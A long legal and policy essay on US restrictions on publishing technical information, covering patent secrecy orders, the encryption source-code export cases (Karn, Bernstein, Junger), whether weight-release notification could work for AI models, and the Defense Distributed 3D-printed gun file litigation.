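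The USPTO first screens every application, including provisional ones, for subjects such as weapons, encryption and aerospace. According to a court motion described in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this alongside their other work and spend little more than two minutes on each application. The two unions that filed the motion wanted to show that national security is a minor part of the office's work, so they had a reason to understate the work involved. However, a former commissioner of patents gave a similar account and said a few dozen employees were involved.

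The patent office sends potentially sensitive applications to the relevant agencies, such as the Navy or the Energy Department. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* notes that each person who reviews an application must sign a dated acknowledgment. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order.

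Outsiders cannot check how agencies decide on secrecy orders. A 1971 list of sensitive subjects and a redacted 2009 list are public, but the government had not released its current criteria when the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reviewed the program.

There are three types of secrecy order. The first, essentially an export control, lets the applicant use the information for ordinary business and file patent applications in certain countries, but forbids any disclosure that would be an unlawful export. The second requires the applicant to handle the application like any other classified document. The third, the general secrecy order, covers everything else, including orders that civilian agencies request. The ITAR treat information under a secrecy order as technical data, so an order can bring even a dual-use invention under these weapons rules.

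While a secrecy order is in force, the USPTO keeps examining the application, and the applicant must keep responding to the office or lose the claim to a patent. If the invention is patentable, the USPTO won't grant the patent until the order ends.

A secrecy order lasts for one year, and the Commissioner must renew it whenever the agency reports that the national interest still requires secrecy. The Act sets no limit on renewals. In wartime or an emergency declared by the President, orders can continue without annual review. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, and the congressional report found that orders continued without review on that basis until March 1979.

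Someone who knowingly and willfully discloses the invention without permission faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, which ends any claim to compensation.

An applicant can petition to lift or loosen a secrecy order, or to get permission to tell particular people. The USPTO forwards the petition to the responsible defense agency. The USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also allows an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce but offers no obvious way to go further. Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, warns in *Your patent sucks* that an inventor can't go to court to get the order lifted.

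Section 183 lets the inventor seek compensation for damage caused by the secrecy order and for the government's use of the invention. If the two sides can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. An inventor who can't afford a lawsuit may get no more than the 75%.

Proving the loss is harder. In 1980, the court in *Constant v. United States* accepted that lost financing, lost licensing deals and blocked demonstrations could support a claim. But after a trial the inventor got nothing, because the evidence of damage was too speculative. This will often happen, since inventors under a secrecy order can't show the product to the customers whose interest would prove its value.

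### Two orders from 1978

The best-known orders concerned encryption. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, applied for a patent on a cipher device and received a secrecy order instead. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) attributes the order to the National Security Agency (NSA). According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), Davida was told of the possible fine and prison term, but not why it was necessary to impose the order, how long it would last or whether anyone could appeal.

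The other order covered the phasorphone, a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai, William Raike and two associates had designed for telephones and citizens' band radios. Time reported that it cost about $100, far less than similar devices, and that the NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, both of which they turned down.

The NSA's declassified history, quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that neither the agency's research directorate nor its communications security directorate wanted the scrambler classified. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that Nicolai used well-known techniques for spreading a signal across many frequencies, and that it was "too late to try to close the door" with secrecy orders. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, asked for one anyway. He chose to "err on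 the side of national security", according to a passage from the history that a reader posted under Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

Both sets of inventors protested, and the press took up their cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order in October. These cases are poor evidence of how a typical order ends, because most orders get no press coverage. But the scrambler case shows that an agency could stop a private inventor from disclosing techniques its own experts considered public.

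### How many orders are in force

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* publishes the USPTO's figures through fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, Hansen gives the total number of secrecy orders in force and the number imposed on private inventors. An anonymous web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), gives the numbers of new and rescinded orders for that year. The article's date must be wrong, since it reports 2025 figures, but those figures account exactly for the change in the total.

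| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

More secrecy orders are in effect now than the 6,149 that Congress reported for the end of 1958, after years of Cold War growth, mainly because agencies seldom allow an order to end. In fiscal 2025, they did so for fewer than one order in 200.

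Private inventors received about 18% of the new orders in 2025 and 12% over the six years. The USPTO calls these "John Doe" orders. Most of the others cover inventions that the government helped to develop, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). The John Doe share varies so much from year to year that no single year's figure means much.

The cause of the jump in 2024 is not clear from the figures. The Navy sponsored 168 of that year's new orders and the Air Force 113, and the number of classified orders rose from 8 to 103. The share of new orders that were of the export control type fell from about two thirds between 2020 and 2023 to about two fifths in 2024.

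An ordinary applicant is very unlikely to receive a secrecy order. About 600,000 applications are filed each year, according to the unions' motion, so even in 2024 fewer than one in 1,500 led to an order. In more than 25 years of practice, Hansen had never had a client receive one.

### Can the government forbid an inventor to speak?

A secrecy order looks very much like a prior restraint, because it stops people from describing their own ideas on an agency's judgment, before any court has reviewed it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that if the government classified AI research, it would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Many secrecy orders would probably fail that test if courts applied it, because the Act requires only that disclosure would be "detrimental".

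The government can reply that applying for a patent is voluntary and that security review is a condition of getting a valuable monopoly. The Act also offers compensation if the review leads to a secrecy order. Most orders concern inventions the government helped to develop, and those inventors may already have agreed to secrecy.

This is a good answer for defense contractors, but a weaker one for John Doe orders. Refusing the patent would be enough to hold the inventor to the bargain, but the order also forbids disclosures that may have been legal the day before the inventor filed. The government needs this broader power because an order that withheld the patent but let the inventor publish would keep nothing secret. However, the restriction on publishing also makes the power constitutionally doubtful.

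No court seems to have settled whether secrecy orders violate the First Amendment. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who invented a defense against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014, partly on First Amendment grounds. In September 2015 the judge refused to dismiss the whole case. The government settled that December for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, so there was no trial. The unions' 2025 lawsuit concerns bargaining rights and does not challenge secrecy orders.

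Two 2025 papers on AI policy mention the Act as a possible precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it among existing American restrictions on research, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests studying it as a way to protect algorithmic secrets. The USPTO does not break down its totals by technology, so they don't show whether any orders already cover AI. The Act would be a weak tool for protecting algorithmic secrets because it applies only to people who file for patents. As the second paper observes, AI developers increasingly leave their algorithmic advances unpublished for commercial reasons, and the USPTO can't screen an advance if the company never files an application.

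## How did encryption source code come to be freely publishable?

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until January 2000, an American generally needed a license to post the source code of a strong encryption program on the internet. Now anyone can post it, usually without telling the government. The government changed the rule while three lawsuits challenging it were pending, and none led to a lasting judgment that the old rule was unconstitutional.

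### A free book and a controlled disk

Programmers write software as *source code*, in a language such as C that trained people can read. A program called a compiler then translates it into *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer can execute.

In the early 1990s encryption software was on the Munitions List, mainly because the government wanted to keep reading other countries' messages. Phil Karn, an engineer, tested how far the controls went. In February 1994, according to the State Department's *Defendants' Statement of Material Facts*, he asked the department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. According to an index of the case papers in *Legal Cases*, from the digital rights group EFF, the department answered that the book was in the public domain and outside its jurisdiction.

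Karn then asked about a disk containing source code from the book. In June 1995 the State Department (1995) rejected Karn's final appeal and confirmed that the disk was a defense article. A reader in Paris could therefore buy the book and type in the code, but Karn could not mail the disk there without a license.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. The ordinary EAR exclusion would then have freed any program whose author put it on a public website, but the Commerce Department made encryption software ineligible for that exclusion. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Part 734*, a 2001 edition of the rules, still contained this restriction. It also treated posting encryption software online as an export unless the person took adequate precautions against unauthorized transfers abroad, though by then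 most open source code was exempt from that provision.

The Bureau of Industry and Security still gives the original justification in section 742.15 of the EAR. The government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for any ideas it conveys. On this view, a disk of source code is closer to a machine than to a book. This fits how most people use encryption, but it is a poor reason to treat a disk differently from a page, since a scanner can turn the page into a computer file. The government saw the problem and reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

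### Karn: the disk stays controlled

Karn sued, and in 1996 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Judge Charles Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered the source code, but held that the government was regulating the disk for what it could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. He also declined to second-guess the government about national security.

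Karn appealed. In 1997 the appeals court sent the case back because the Commerce Department had taken over regulating encryption exports. The case was still undecided when the rules changed in 2000, and Karn agreed to let the court dismiss it as moot. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, the web page about the lawsuit, Karn writes that this was less satisfying than winning, but "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

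### Bernstein: a victory that the court withdrew

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, designed a cipher called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as a mathematical paper, source code in C, and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a license to export any of them. It dropped this requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

Snuffle was partly a political argument. The ITAR controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd, because a programmer could easily build a cipher around a published hash function, and Snuffle showed how. The source code took up fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

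Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein, first against the ITAR and then, after the transfer, against the EAR. The Ninth Circuit upheld that ruling two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, reasoned that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to express ideas more precisely than they could in prose. She concluded that requiring a license before they publish it is a prior restraint.

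The government had replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher answered that people read source code, while a computer cannot run it until a compiler has translated it. Fletcher also held that a useful function does not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, and Fletcher reasoned that this should not give the government power to license speech.

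The licensing procedure also lacked the safeguards that courts require of a prior restraint. The Justice Department had found a similar problem with the ITAR in 1978. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the President. No court could review a refusal.

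Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to exchange ideas, but argued that most people who want encryption code just want to encrypt something, so exporting it is more like supplying a tool than like speaking. He was probably right about most users, though Bernstein's unfinished program was a poor example of a tool. Judge Myron Bright, who joined the majority, saw some merit in the dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might take up the question.

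The majority described its holding as narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code. The government had not argued that publication would cause direct and immediate harm to national security, so the court did not have to consider a program whose publication would.

The ruling lasted less than five months. In June 1999 the government asked for a rehearing, as announced in the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). On September 30, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit granted a rehearing before a larger panel of judges and withdrew the May opinion. The government issued the new regulations before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Judge Patel.

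Bernstein continued his lawsuit, arguing that the new rules were still too burdensome. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Judge Patel ruled for the government in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. The judge did not decide whether requiring programmers to notify the government is constitutional.

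### Junger: code is speech, but speech the government may regulate

Peter Junger, the law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs for a course, asked the Commerce Department in 1997 how it classified five of them. The department decided that four fell under ECCN 5D002, the entry for encryption software. It also decided that Junger could export a chapter of his textbook in print without a license, but would need one for an electronic copy of the book if it contained the controlled code.

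In *Junger v. Daley*, the trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that people mostly export encryption code for its function. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects computer source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

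The court said that source code's function does not decide whether it is speech, but matters when a judge asks whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate that speech. It discussed *intermediate scrutiny*, a test that is easier for the government to pass than the one for most prior restraints. Under this test, the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but said the evidence did not settle whether it did in this case. It returned the case to the trial judge to consider the new regulations.

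### The law that the three cases left

Of the three cases, only *Junger* left a binding precedent. Federal courts in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, must treat source code as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether requiring a license to export source code is unconstitutional, and its holding does not mention object code.

The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion binds no one. Other judges may be persuaded by its reasoning or by Judge Patel's earlier rulings, but they are just as free to follow Judge Richey, who reached the opposite result in *Karn*. *Bernstein* therefore did not settle whether programmers have a right to publish encryption code without a license. They can do so mainly because of a regulation, which the Commerce Department could amend.

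### From a license to an email

On January 14, 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) created a license exception for encryption source code, partly to take account of the "open source" approach to software development. Programmers could post code without asking permission if it was publicly available and they did not charge a royalty for commercial products made with it. They had to send a copy of the code or its internet address, by the time they posted it, to both the Commerce Department and the "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator", whose mailbox is at the National Security Agency.

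There was no waiting period, and the agencies had no power to refuse. A programmer could not knowingly send the code to certain embargoed countries, but posting it on a public website did not count as doing so.

The lawsuits probably encouraged this change, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same rule relaxed controls on commercial encryption products, which were not at issue in the three cases. In October the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) relaxed the controls further by removing a 30-day waiting period for some destinations and letting exporters classify certain products themselves. The government was giving up much of its attempt to slow the spread of encryption by both professors and software companies.

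| Period | Status of publicly available source code in electronic form | What the publisher had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Until late 1996 | On the Munitions List | Get a State Department license |
| Late 1996 to January 2000 | Subject to the EAR | Get a Commerce Department license |
| January 2000 to September 2016 | Subject to the EAR, with a license exception | Email the code or its address to both agencies |
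| September 2016 to March 2021 | Outside the EAR once the publisher gave notice | Send the same email |
| Since March 2021 | Outside the EAR | Send an email only for "non-standard cryptography" |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) mostly updated the control list to match an agreement among exporting countries, but it also turned the license exception into an exclusion. People who passed the code on therefore no longer had to meet the exception's terms.

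Compiled programs (object code) had already been outside the EAR since January 2011, provided that their source code was public and the publisher had given notice. For more than five years, a project's website could therefore offer a compiled program that was not subject to the regulations alongside source code that still was.

Publicly available encryption source code is outside the EAR if it meets the conditions in section 742.15(b), as both that section and section 734.17 state. But traces of the earlier controls remain in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* and make the current text confusing. Section 734.7(b) keeps published encryption software subject to the EAR, with an exception only for object code, and a note to section 734.3 states that source code in electronic form "remains subject to the EAR". A programmer who read only those two provisions would conclude that the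 old controls were still in force.

Section 734.17 also gives encryption software its own definition of "export". The definition covers sending the software abroad, making it available online to people abroad without adequate precautions, and giving it to a foreign embassy or affiliate in the United States. It does not mention releasing source code to an individual foreign national in the United States, which would be a deemed export for other software. So a professor who gives an unpublished encryption program to a Brazilian student in Ohio does not seem to be exporting it, though unpublished *technology* for developing encryption gets no such treatment.

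In the latest change, in March 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the email requirement for most projects as part of another update to match the international list. Only source code that performs "non-standard cryptography" now requires notice. The EAR define this as proprietary or unpublished cryptography, including methods that no recognized standards body has approved and that nobody has otherwise published. The royalty condition no longer applies either.

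### One open-source project today

Suppose three programmers in Oregon write a program that encrypts backup files. It uses AES, a cipher the US government adopted as a standard in 2001. Encryption is the program's main purpose, so they assume it falls under 5D002.

While the code is in a private repository, it is subject to the EAR. If its developers email it to a tester in Brazil, they are exporting it and should check that a license exception covers the export, as one does for most encryption products.

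They then open the repository to everyone. Under the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, a guide for open-source developers, the next step is to check whether the source code is openly available on the internet and whether it implements non-standard cryptography. The code is openly available, and AES is a published standard, so the programmers don't have to notify the government. The source code and the compiled versions they offer for download are both outside the EAR.

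A year later, one of them adds a cipher of their own invention. They should email the repository's address to both agencies before they post the new code, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR* treats source code as excluded "once the email notification" has gone out. Posting the cipher arguably "publishes" it and so makes notice unnecessary, but on that reading the notice requirement would cover almost nothing, and sending an email is easier than arguing the point.

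They can keep improving the cipher at that address without sending another notice. If they move the repository, they must send the new address. If they had sent a copy of the code instead of a link, they would have to send a new copy each time they changed how the encryption worked.

Finally, a company builds the code into a commercial backup product and keeps its own source code secret. The programmers' code stays outside the EAR, but the product does not qualify for the same exclusion. The company must classify the product and find a license exception or another basis for exporting it.

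### Would notification work for AI models?

Encryption offers an appealing precedent for the posting of AI model weights, which lets anyone download and run a model. Programmers stayed free to publish, and notification gave the government a record of what they had published and where. Notification is also much milder than the proposals to license weights, which raise harder constitutional questions.

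Governments have tried requiring AI developers to report on their models, but the main rules apply whether or not a model is publicly released. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, their safety test results and who possessed the weights. In September 2024, BIS proposed collecting these reports every quarter. The Republican Party promised in its platform that year to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before BIS had completed the rule. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers, including those who release their weights openly, to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches a threshold for "systemic risk".

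Open-source developers have practical reasons to object to a notice rule for model weights. A large company can easily send an email, but hobbyists constantly post modified versions of other people's models, and many would never hear of the requirement. BIS's experience supports their objection. It collected notices about ordinary encryption for two decades, then stopped requiring them, presumably because it learned very little from another link to another copy of AES. A notice rule for weights would need a threshold that excludes routine releases.

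Developers may also fear that a register would be a first step towards licensing. For encryption, notice replaced a license, but developers already post weights without telling BIS, so for them notice would be a new restriction. That does not make it a bad idea, but they have less reason than Karn to welcome it.

A register could still be useful. It would give officials someone to contact when they found a serious flaw, and it could alert them to a capable model from a little-known group. They would hear about a famous company's release anyway.

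The comparison is weakest on what the government can learn from a link. A specialist at the National Security Agency could work out how a cipher operated by reading its source code, but nobody can tell from reading a file of weights whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. Officials would have to run the model and test it, which takes time, or rely on the developer's own tests. A useful notice would therefore have to contain more than a link and arrive some time before the release. The longer the wait, and the more officials can demand during it, the more the notice resembles the licensing system that the Ninth Circuit criticized.

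A notice also could not stop or undo a release. This was acceptable for encryption in 2000 because the government had largely stopped trying to keep the code from spreading. But if officials believed a particular model was too dangerous to publish, they would receive the email only when the model became available, and by then other people could have copied it.

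## What did the dispute over 3D-printed gun files decide?

In 2012, Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes gun ownership, began posting computer files for making guns. Federal and state officials have tried to restrict the files since 2013, but no court has settled whether the First Amendment protects them. Under current federal regulation, an American generally needs a license to post a ready-to-use file for most guns on the open internet, but can freely publish most other plans for the same guns.

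| Court | What it decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, 2016 | The State Department could keep the files offline while the company's lawsuit continued | Whether that violated the First Amendment |
| Federal court in Seattle, 2018–2019 | The State Department broke procedural rules when it agreed to free the files | Whether it could free them by following the rules |
| Ninth Circuit, 2021 | The states could not challenge the transfer of the files to the Commerce Department | Whether Commerce's own restriction is constitutional |
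| Third Circuit, 2026 | Code is not automatically speech, and the company had not shown that its files were | Whether gun files can qualify, and whether New Jersey may ban them if they do |

### The Liberator and the State Department's letter

The company's best-known file is for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer can make. It also offers files for the lower receiver of the AR-15 rifle, the part that holds the others together. Davis (2016) explains in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* that this is the only part of the rifle that federal law treats as a firearm, and that it normally carries the serial number. A person who makes a receiver at home can buy the remaining parts anonymously and build an untraceable rifle.

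Federal law allowed Americans to do this for their own use, and the lawsuit could not have changed that. The dispute with the State Department was about whether people in other countries could download the files.

On May 8, 2013, the department told the company in a letter that the files might contain technical data under the ITAR, and that posting them for foreigners to download was an export that needed its approval. The company took the files down, then asked DDTC to determine whether they were on the Munitions List (a *commodity jurisdiction* request). The regulations provide for a preliminary answer within 10 working days, but DDTC did not rule until June 2015. The company had already sued, in May 2015 according to *The Right to Share Arms?*, an article from a University of North Carolina law journal. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files,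 joined the suit.

### The Fifth Circuit weighs the harms

The company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have let it post files while the case continued. To decide such a request, a court considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without the order, whether that injury outweighs the harm to the other side, and whether the order would serve the public interest.

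The trial judge refused the injunction because of the last two questions, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. Davis, writing for the majority, declined to address whether the company was likely to win. He reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would make the company wait until the end of the case, but if the court wrongly granted it, the new files "would remain online essentially forever" (quoted in 600 Camp's *Have Gun Will Enjoin*).

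This reasoning was weak for the Liberator, because third-party sites such as The Pirate Bay were already sharing every file the company had taken down. It was stronger for files the company had not yet posted, including milling instructions for a metal AR-15 receiver.

Judge Edith Jones dissented. She argued that the State Department was imposing a prior restraint on lawful, unclassified speech, and that the statute's power over exports did not naturally extend to publishing on an American website. According to Weinberg's *An Early Look at How Courts Think About Exporting*, the majority had largely accepted the department's claim of harm to national security, but Jones examined it and found it badly lacking.

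The company asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court refused by nine votes to five, according to the order and dissent by Judges Davis and Elrod. Judge Jennifer Elrod objected that ten other federal appeals courts require judges to consider who is likely to win before refusing an injunction in a free-speech case. In a passage reproduced by FindLaw, she wrote that the majority had treated the words "national security" as a "magic spell". She also rejected the idea that the company's loss was merely temporary, since losing the right to speak even briefly counts as irreparable harm.

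The dissenters had the better argument about the court's method. Publication can rarely be undone, so a court that considers only the risk of irreversible harm will nearly always let the government stop it. The government could have made the same argument in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court still ruled for the newspapers. But the Fifth Circuit decided only what should happen during the lawsuit, not whether the government could ban the files permanently.

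### A settlement, and a lawsuit to stop it

The company then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017) urged the Court not to take it and cited planned State and Commerce Department rules that would eventually move most civilian firearms to the EAR. The Court declined the case in January 2018.

The government then settled on terms that gave the company almost everything it wanted. In the agreement, signed in June 2018, the State Department promised to do the following:

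- finish the rule that would take the files off the Munitions List
- exclude them temporarily until the rule was ready
- send the company a letter approving the files for unlimited distribution
- pay nearly $40,000 towards the company's costs

The government did not admit violating anyone's rights. Its lawyers had defended the restriction for three years without losing a ruling, so critics suspected a political decision. Another, more ordinary explanation was that the government already planned to stop treating most civilian guns as weapons of war for export purposes.

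Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle on July 30. The next day, Judge Robert Lasnik temporarily blocked the release of the files under the settlement, and in August he issued a preliminary injunction. The states' case was mostly about procedure. The State Department had not given Congress the 30 days' notice that the Arms Export Control Act requires before the government removes an item from the Munitions List. It had also not explained why files it had recently described as a threat to national security were now harmless. In November 2019, Lasnik ruled for the states on both grounds and struck down the temporary exclusion and the letter.

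Lasnik acknowledged that his orders limited the company's speech, but noted that federal export law still let it email or mail the files to people inside the United States. From August to November 2018, customers in the United States ordered files through the company's website, and the company mailed them on USB drives or memory cards.

### From State to Commerce

On January 23, 2020, the two departments published the rules they had been planning. In March, the rules moved most non-automatic firearms from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. Machine guns and silencers stayed under the ITAR, so the State Department still controls technical data for making them.

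Under the EAR's ordinary rule for published information, the transfer would have removed export controls from any gun file posted on a public website. The Commerce Department prevented this by adding paragraph (c) to section 734.7. Its 2018 proposal had no such paragraph, so the addition was a partial retreat from the settlement, which would have freed the files completely.

About 20 states sued again, arguing that Commerce's restriction had gaps that the ITAR did not have. Judge Richard Jones, also in Seattle, blocked the transfer of gun files in March 2020, just before it took effect, so those files stayed on the Munitions List while the guns moved to Commerce's control.

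In April 2021, the Ninth Circuit overturned this order by two votes to one. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the "designation" of items as defense articles, and the majority read this to cover removing items from the list as well as adding them. A separate provision of the Export Control Reform Act shielded Commerce's half of the transfer from judicial review. The majority's reading of "designation" is open to doubt, since removing an item is not the most natural meaning of designating it. But it would be odd if courts could review only removals, and this would favor control over release.

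The court ruled on the states' challenge under administrative law. It did not decide whether a publisher could challenge paragraph (c) under the First Amendment, and no other court appears to have done so.

### What section 734.7(c) catches

According to the text in eCFR, a file remains subject to the EAR, even though the public can get it, if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is software or technology for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, controlled under one of four ECCNs.
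- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is in an electronic format, "such as AMF or G-code".
- It is "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or other equipment that uses it to make the gun, frame or receiver.

The 2020 version listed only 0A501, then the general entry for firearms other than shotguns. An amendment in April 2024 added 0A506, 0A507 and 0A509, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had created new entries that separated semi-automatic guns from the rest. The paragraph still does not mention 0A502, the entry for shotguns, or cover a file that makes only a magazine or a trigger.

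Suppose a machinist in Ohio writes a program that turns a block of aluminum into a finished AR-15 receiver, using G-code, the language that controls where a milling machine moves and cuts. If the machinist posts the program on an open website, it meets every condition. People in almost any country could download it, and nearly all of those exports need a license, so the machinist cannot lawfully post it there without one.

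Suppose the machinist posts a PDF with dimensioned drawings of the same receiver and an article on how to machine it. Anyone who wants to make the part must still build a digital model or program the machine, so the drawings are not ready for insertion and count as published. Paragraph (c) also would not cover the G-code if the machinist printed it in a book, because the paragraph applies only to what is posted online. A reader could still scan the code or type it in, as with Schneier's encryption textbook.

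Files between these two are harder to classify. A 3D printer usually cannot read a digital model directly, so a program called a slicer first cuts the model into layers and writes the G-code. AMF, one of the regulation's own examples, is a model format and normally needs this step. A file that needs only a routine, automatic conversion is therefore probably still controlled. STL, the format most hobbyists use, works much like AMF and should be treated the same way. An editable design file that someone has to finish or repair before a slicer can use it has a much better claim to be free of control.

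The words "posting on the internet" leave another gap. If the machinist puts the G-code on a disk in a public library, it seems to count as published under the ordinary rule, because nobody has posted it online. Blackman and Flores (2026), lawyers for Defense Distributed, say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that their client has handed out files at a library in Austin. A publisher who relied on this reading would still be taking a risk, because if anyone copied the disk onto a website, that posting would fall under paragraph (c).

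### New Jersey makes sharing a crime

Export law does not stop Americans from sharing gun files with one another, so some states have written their own restrictions. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing files for use by the state's residents. That November, the legislature made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed people in New Jersey.

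| | EAR, section 734.7(c) | New Jersey's law |
|---|---|---|
| What the file makes | A complete firearm, frame or receiver | Any of these, a magazine or another component |
| How someone shares it | By posting it on the internet | By any means, including mail |
| How complete it must be | Ready to insert into the machine | A digital model or similar instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer |
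| Whom it keeps from getting the file | Mainly people abroad | Anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer |

The state's definition of a 3D printer includes any computer-driven device that makes an object from a digital model, which seems broad enough to cover a milling machine.

Defense Distributed resumed distributing the files online in 2020, but it now screens visitors and sends the files over an encrypted connection. It refuses people outside the United States and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms license.

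Courts spent years deciding where the company's challenge to the New Jersey law should be heard. A federal judge in Texas transferred the claims to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit ruled a year later that the transfer was a mistake, but by then it had no power to bring the claims back, and the New Jersey court declined three times to return them. That court dismissed the case in 2023 and invited the company to file a more detailed complaint explaining what was expressive about its files, but the company appealed instead.

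The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* on February 12, 2026 (Krause, 2026). The court rejected the plaintiffs' claim that the words "may be used" made the law too vague, because whether a file can program a printer is a question of fact that a jury can answer. The plaintiffs also claimed a Second Amendment right to make guns at home. The court did not decide whether that right exists, because the complaint did not name anyone who had tried to print a gun and been prevented.

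### When is machine code speech?

The company mainly argued that all computer code is speech. Courts had come close to this view in the encryption cases, *Bernstein* and *Junger*. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment covers code that a programmer shares with other programmers, but it upheld a ban on distributing a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs because the ban targeted what the code did.

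Krause distinguished whether the First Amendment *covers* the code, meaning that it applies at all, from whether it *protects* the code, meaning that the restriction is unconstitutional. A law against ransomware, for example, does not raise a free-speech problem just because ransomware is code.

The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that a court cannot assume it does. It does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent. A court should consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. Under this approach, a designer who sends an annotated model to a colleague for criticism has a good claim to be speaking, but someone who sends G-code straight to a milling machine does not.

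Krause rejected the comparison of code to a musical score in *Junger*, because playing a score is always expressive, while code can carry out a task without expressing anything. Krause preferred a comparison with aeronautical charts, which some courts treat as products, like a compass, even though they convey information. But the chart cases were about whether a publisher must pay for injuries caused by mistakes in a chart, so they don't establish that a state could make it a crime to distribute accurate ones.

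The court never applied its test to a particular gun file, because the complaint did not explain what each file was. It listed file formats and "files concerning" the Liberator pistol, but did not identify which files could program a printer. The judges could not rule out that some contained the pistol's history, which the New Jersey law does not cover. The complaint also asserted, without explanation, that every file had technical, artistic and political value.

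The company had alleged that its files are "mere information stores" that do not run on their own, and that making a gun takes additional software and human judgment. This is a reasonable argument for treating a design file like a blueprint. It is less persuasive for G-code, because a person may only have to load the material and press a button, and *Corley* held that a brief human step does not turn a function into speech.

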